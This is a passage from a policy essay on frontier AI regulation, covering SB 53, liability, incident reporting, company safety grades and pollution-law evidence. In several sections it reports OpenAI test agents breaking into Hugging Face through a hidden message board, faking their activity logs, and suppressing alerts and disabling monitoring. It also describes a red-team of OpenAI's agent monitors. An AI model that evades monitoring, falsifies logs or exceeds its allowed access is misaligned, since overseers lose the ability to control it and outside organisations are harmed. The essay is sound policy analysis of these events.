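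The argument is weaker if nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose it could lie anywhere between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, the range of the ceilings that MIRI and Aguirre propose. The expected danger then rises gradually across that range, even though the real danger would jump at one point. That makes b smaller, so a limit at any one number is less clearly better than a price. Better tests for dangerous abilities would narrow the range and strengthen the case for a limit.

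A legislature that caps compute also has to choose the right limit, and the same amount of compute can produce more dangerous models as algorithms improve. Liability gives a company too little incentive to prevent disasters whose damages would exceed its assets. A tax on large training runs would avoid the problem with liability because the company pays before anything goes wrong, but officials would have to guess the right rate.

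Governments can combine prices and quantity limits. Marc Roberts and Michael Spence showed in *Effluent Charges and Licenses under Uncertainty* (1976) that a well-designed combination does at least as well as either one alone. Aguirre's plan has roughly this form, with a compute cap for the most extreme systems and strict liability for powerful ones below the cap.

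## Whether duties change what developers do

Audits, monitoring and delays are worthwhile only if they change what developers do. If duties work, companies should run more tests, find problems earlier, and sometimes delay or change a release because of what they found. Serious incidents should also become less common over time. This is the most important measure, but it is easy to misread because companies that monitor their models better also discover incidents they would once have missed. A rise in reported incidents during a law's first years could therefore mean that monitoring has improved.

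It is also hard to know what companies would have done without a law. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and twelve had done so by the end of 2025, before any American frontier law took effect. CSIS found that the state bills that passed were modest and mirrored industry practice. A framework published in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that a law changed anything. Researchers would ideally compare companies covered by a law with similar companies that are not, but California's SB 53 covers most leading American developers.

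### The first year of SB 53

In January 2026, SB 53 added a penalty for a company that breaks its own framework. Companies can limit their exposure by choosing what goes into the framework. Anthropic, for example, published a compliance framework for the act in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. California will find it harder to enforce promises that appear only in the voluntary document.

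The first public accusation came within six weeks. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and accused the company of releasing it without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

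OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model didn't. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode saw no ambiguity in the documents. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

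The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had published both its framework and the model's risk level. Supporters of disclosure hope outsiders will use such information to hold companies to their plans. But the dispute also shows how a developer can defend itself by interpreting its own rules, and California has no official who decides what a framework means before a release. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is probably small compared with the cost of delaying a leading coding model for several weeks.

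### Why nobody had to report the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a harder test of the law. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Around 1,200 agents had found the hidden message board, and 700 had joined the attack. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity as early as May. OpenAI's monitoring failed by the standard of earlier discovery.

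On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told state lawmakers that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the act.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the reporting duty arguably didn't apply. Nobody was hurt, so the attack could qualify only as an incident in which a model deceives its developer. That category has three conditions:

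- **Deception.** The model must have used deceptive techniques to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. In July outsiders didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
- **Context.** The deception must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing hacking skill and didn't intend the agents to attack a real company, so the incident probably met this condition.
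- **Catastrophic risk.** The incident must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, since the damage was limited and far from mass casualties.

In late August two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation that changed the first answer. They found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which seems to meet most definitions of deception. A company could still dispute whether the third condition was met. But the state needed an investigation to learn whether the incident was reportable, even though reports are supposed to provide the facts that justify investigating.

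Even a mandatory report might have revealed little, because the state laws require not much more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena want companies to report stolen models and losses of control whether or not anyone is harmed, along with unexpected behaviour and security failures. They would have companies file most reports on a regular schedule, keep rapid deadlines for emergencies, and let officials investigate. They also want minimum standards for risk assessments, because a company that must report only what its assessments find can avoid reporting by assessing less.

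Mission Local found that SB 53 also failed to cover other cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta entered outside systems. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. That is plausible because several conditions could trigger the vetoed bill's duties and it required yearly audits, but no court or agency ever interpreted it. An audit might also have missed the weakness in OpenAI's test environment.

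The public record will improve somewhat in January 2027. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the Office of Emergency Services must then begin publishing annual reports on incidents, and the attorney general must begin publishing annual reports on whistleblower disclosures. Until those reports appear, outsiders can't tell whether a company had nothing to report or failed to report something.

### Enforcement in California and Europe

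California has pursued OpenAI more forcefully than the reporting rules would lead one to expect. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed the company at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

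Bonta calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices he objects to (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened.

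Public nuisance law is much older than SB 53, so California could have brought that claim without any AI law. If Bonta wins, a court could require stronger precautions than SB 53 does, but only from one company and only after an attack.

The lawsuit also gives companies a reason to disclose less. Part of Bonta's evidence is OpenAI's own report, in early October, that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A rival that found the same flaw and didn't report it would have given him less evidence. If the law required every developer to make the same reports, companies would have less to gain by withholding them.

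The EU's AI Office has been able to seek fines from providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. Four months is too short to judge enforcement, since an investigation into a frontier model could easily last longer. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act lets European officials share confidential information with other governments under an agreement, so the United States could learn from incident reports that its own laws don't require.

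### What made OpenAI change its practices

OpenAI changed several practices in 2026 in ways that supporters of duties would welcome. On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks. The model had failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI used those failures to write better tests.

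In August, after the Hugging Face attack and the finding that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI held back training runs and began rewriting its Preparedness Framework. It also promised to add safeguards earlier in development, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it set up a voluntary system for disclosing misaligned behaviour and published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports covering the previous half-year.

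Frightening results and a public embarrassment seem to explain these changes better than any statute, although OpenAI said its August measures were not just a reaction to the attack. The response to Astra is the most likely effect of the law. OpenAI's framework promised stronger safeguards for a model at the Critical level. A company might once have ignored such an expensive promise, but doing so now risks a penalty and a lawsuit. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much that risk influenced its executives.

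When the company rewrites its framework, outsiders will be able to see whether it has weakened any threshold, but they can't stop it from doing so. The rewrite will therefore show how much protection the act gives.

Outside access has produced more specific evidence. From 21 July to 11 August, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI uses to watch for misaligned behaviour by its own agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes their unusually deep access. They could read the company's code, the monitors' instructions and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They tried to estimate how much of the agents' work OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could evade or disable the monitoring. They found gaps in both the monitoring's coverage and its resistance to being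 evaded or disabled, and gave OpenAI a 61-page confidential report.

OpenAI later said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, though METR had not checked this, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026). The company has also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as Astra. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the new system, in which automated checks pass suspicious activity to more thorough automated checks and then to human reviewers.

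The review probably contributed to these improvements, but it didn't cause all of them. OpenAI was already changing the system while the testers worked, and the testers examined only the version in use up to 21 July. The review does show that two skilled outsiders could find weaknesses in three weeks that nobody could have found by reading OpenAI's published framework.

No law required OpenAI to let investigators in, and a company that invites them can limit what they investigate. For the separate study of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood records from only 18 days, 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local reported that the researchers also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Illinois's audits won't solve this problem if auditors check only whether a company followed its framework. A right of access like the one Amodei proposes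 would let evaluators choose their own questions.

### What company grades measure

Several groups grade AI companies, and their grades suggest that publishing a safety framework is much easier than writing a good one. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the French non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The best framework earned 35% and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

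The Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, grades companies more broadly. For the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, a panel of experts graded them using 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and plans for controlling much more capable AI. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) instead scored companies on whether they disclosed each of 100 items, such as the sources of their training data.

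| Grading | What it assesses | Results in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Quality of twelve safety frameworks | 8% to 35%, median 18% |
| AI Safety Index | Safety practices of eight companies | C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind, D or D− for the rest |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure by 13 companies | Average of about 40 out of 100, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 |

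All three predate SB 53 taking effect, so they are a baseline for judging the law, not evidence of its effects. The transparency index's average fell from 58 in 2024 partly because of new indicators and newly graded companies, but several large developers also disclosed less than before. By the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute was assessing nine companies and warned that many of them were quietly retreating from safety commitments, KQED reported.

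A high grade for disclosure is weak evidence of safety. IBM ranked first on transparency although it did not build the most capable models, and a company could earn points by truthfully disclosing that its safeguards don't work. A grade for a framework measures the plan, not whether staff follow it. OpenAI shared the top grade in the AI Safety Index about seven months before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and the graders could not have seen which of its training runs lacked monitoring.

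The grades are still useful, and this accident doesn't show that lower-graded companies are safer. OpenAI had models capable enough to cause an accident, and it told the public about this one. A company with a D may have had similar incidents that the public doesn't know about. A low disclosure grade mainly means that outsiders can't check a company's safety, which is a good reason for a regulator to inspect that company first.

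### Evidence from pollution laws

Environmental researchers have studied similar duties for much longer. During the 1980s and 1990s, several American states passed laws like the Massachusetts one on toxic chemicals, which required factories to write plans but did not require them to carry the plans out. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, used records from about 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare states with and without such laws.

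Plants under planning laws cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than they otherwise would have, and were more likely to change their production to create less waste. The effect lasted about six years after a state adopted its law, then became too small to detect, probably because plants found the cheap improvements when they made their first plans and had fewer left to find later. Bennear measured releases in pounds, which doesn't account for how toxic the chemicals were.

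This is the best evidence that a law can work by making managers study their own risks, even if it leaves them free to ignore what they find. But the factories had a financial reason to act on what they learned, because wasting less solvent meant buying less. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model may have to delay its most valuable product. Planning duties will probably work best where safety also helps the company, as with protecting model weights from theft or catching agents that cheat on their work, and worst where the right response is to give up a release.

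The plants also reported their releases to a national database, the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986 after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The law set no limit on releases, but the first figures, published in 1989, surprised investors. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies with reported releases lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, showed that the companies whose shares fell most later reduced their emissions more than others in their industries.

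Reported releases fell by almost half in the database's first decade or so, though stricter pollution rules explain some of that. Some of the reported decline may also not have been real. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared companies' figures with readings from government air monitors. For some chemicals, the monitors did not show the large drops that companies reported, and the pattern of digits in the companies' figures for lead and nitric acid suggested inaccurate reporting.

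Drinking water offers a cleaner comparison, because a 1998 US rule required large water suppliers to mail customers a yearly report on water quality but let small ones publish it in cheaper ways. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) estimates that, among suppliers in Massachusetts, having to mail the report reduced violations of water standards by 30 to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57%.

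In both cases people received a simple measurement, such as pounds released or limits exceeded, and could compare one company with another. AI safety frameworks are long documents in which each company defines its own terms. Regulators could come closer to the toxic-release model by requiring every company to report a few common figures, such as the share of internal agent activity it monitors or how long it took to detect each serious incident. METR's reviewers tried to estimate the share of activity monitored, so it is at least possible to measure. Inspectors would have to check the figures, as air monitors did for lead, or companies might improve only their reports.

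Investors may also react differently to disclosures about AI. Polluters lost value when people learned what pollution they had released, but news that a model is dangerously capable can make its developer look more valuable. Investors would be less likely to mistake figures on monitoring and accidents for good news about the product.

### Whether weak rules lead to stronger ones

Some supporters of strict limits welcome laws like SB 53 as a first step. They expect disclosure to reveal alarming behaviour, officials to gain experience, and the next law to be easier to pass. Others worry that a weak law gives politicians an excuse to stop there, and that campaigners who spend years on disclosure have less time to fight for limits.

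The American record so far gives some support to the optimists. Singer, Bateman and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. They describe it as a first step whose value lies in the evidence it produces for later policy. According to CSIS, California's legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. A year later, Illinois passed a similar law with mandatory audits.

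OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the act by requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing and to improve cybersecurity throughout. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, head of the AI company AI Squared, who thinks this could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford such systems. Kimura accepts that the protections may be necessary anyway. OpenAI had warned in 2025 that start-ups often couldn't absorb the costs of regulation. A weak law can lead powerful companies to support a stronger one, because a company that already pays for a precaution gains if its rivals must pay too.

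But the Hugging Face attack explains OpenAI's change of mind better than eight months under SB 53 does. The existing law mainly made OpenAI's request easier to write, because the company could propose amendments instead of a new regulatory system.

Some evidence also supports the pessimists. When Mission Local asked Governor Newsom's office about the veto of SB 1047, a spokesperson objected that the question ignored SB 53. The spokesperson also said legislators had designed SB 53 to be updated, so the office was not refusing to go further, but the reply shows how a politician can use a modest law to answer people who want a stricter one. The former OpenAI employee Mission Local interviewed thinks the veto set state AI policy back by about two years, which is a long time if Amodei is right about how soon AI could do enormous damage.

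Experiments on public opinion show how this can happen. *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) found that support for a carbon tax was lower when people could also choose a mild measure that enrolled households in green energy by default. Older research on the "foot in the door" tested whether people who agree to a small request become more willing to grant a large one. Beaman and colleagues (1983) combined the results of many such experiments and found a small effect at best, with nearly half of the studies showing no effect or the opposite one. Neither line of research studied legislatures, which respond to lobbying and disasters as well as to public opinion.

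Weak laws probably don't create much demand for strong ones, but they make it easier to act when an accident does. They do most harm when they prevent later action. A federal disclosure law that overrides state laws, as Anthropic's leaked draft would have done, could stop a state like Illinois from passing a version of California's law with audits added. An advocate of strict limits can therefore support SB 53, which had no stronger competing bill in 2025, and still oppose a federal law with the same duties if it bars states from going further.

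Hagmann and colleagues also found that support for the tax recovered when people learned how little the milder measure would achieve. California's first incident summary could have the opposite effect. If the Hugging Face attack and similar break-ins didn't meet the reporting threshold, the summary may show few or no incidents for a year in which AI models from several companies broke into other organisations' systems. Legislators could correct this misleading picture by asking the Office of Emergency Services to list the known incidents that fell outside the law.
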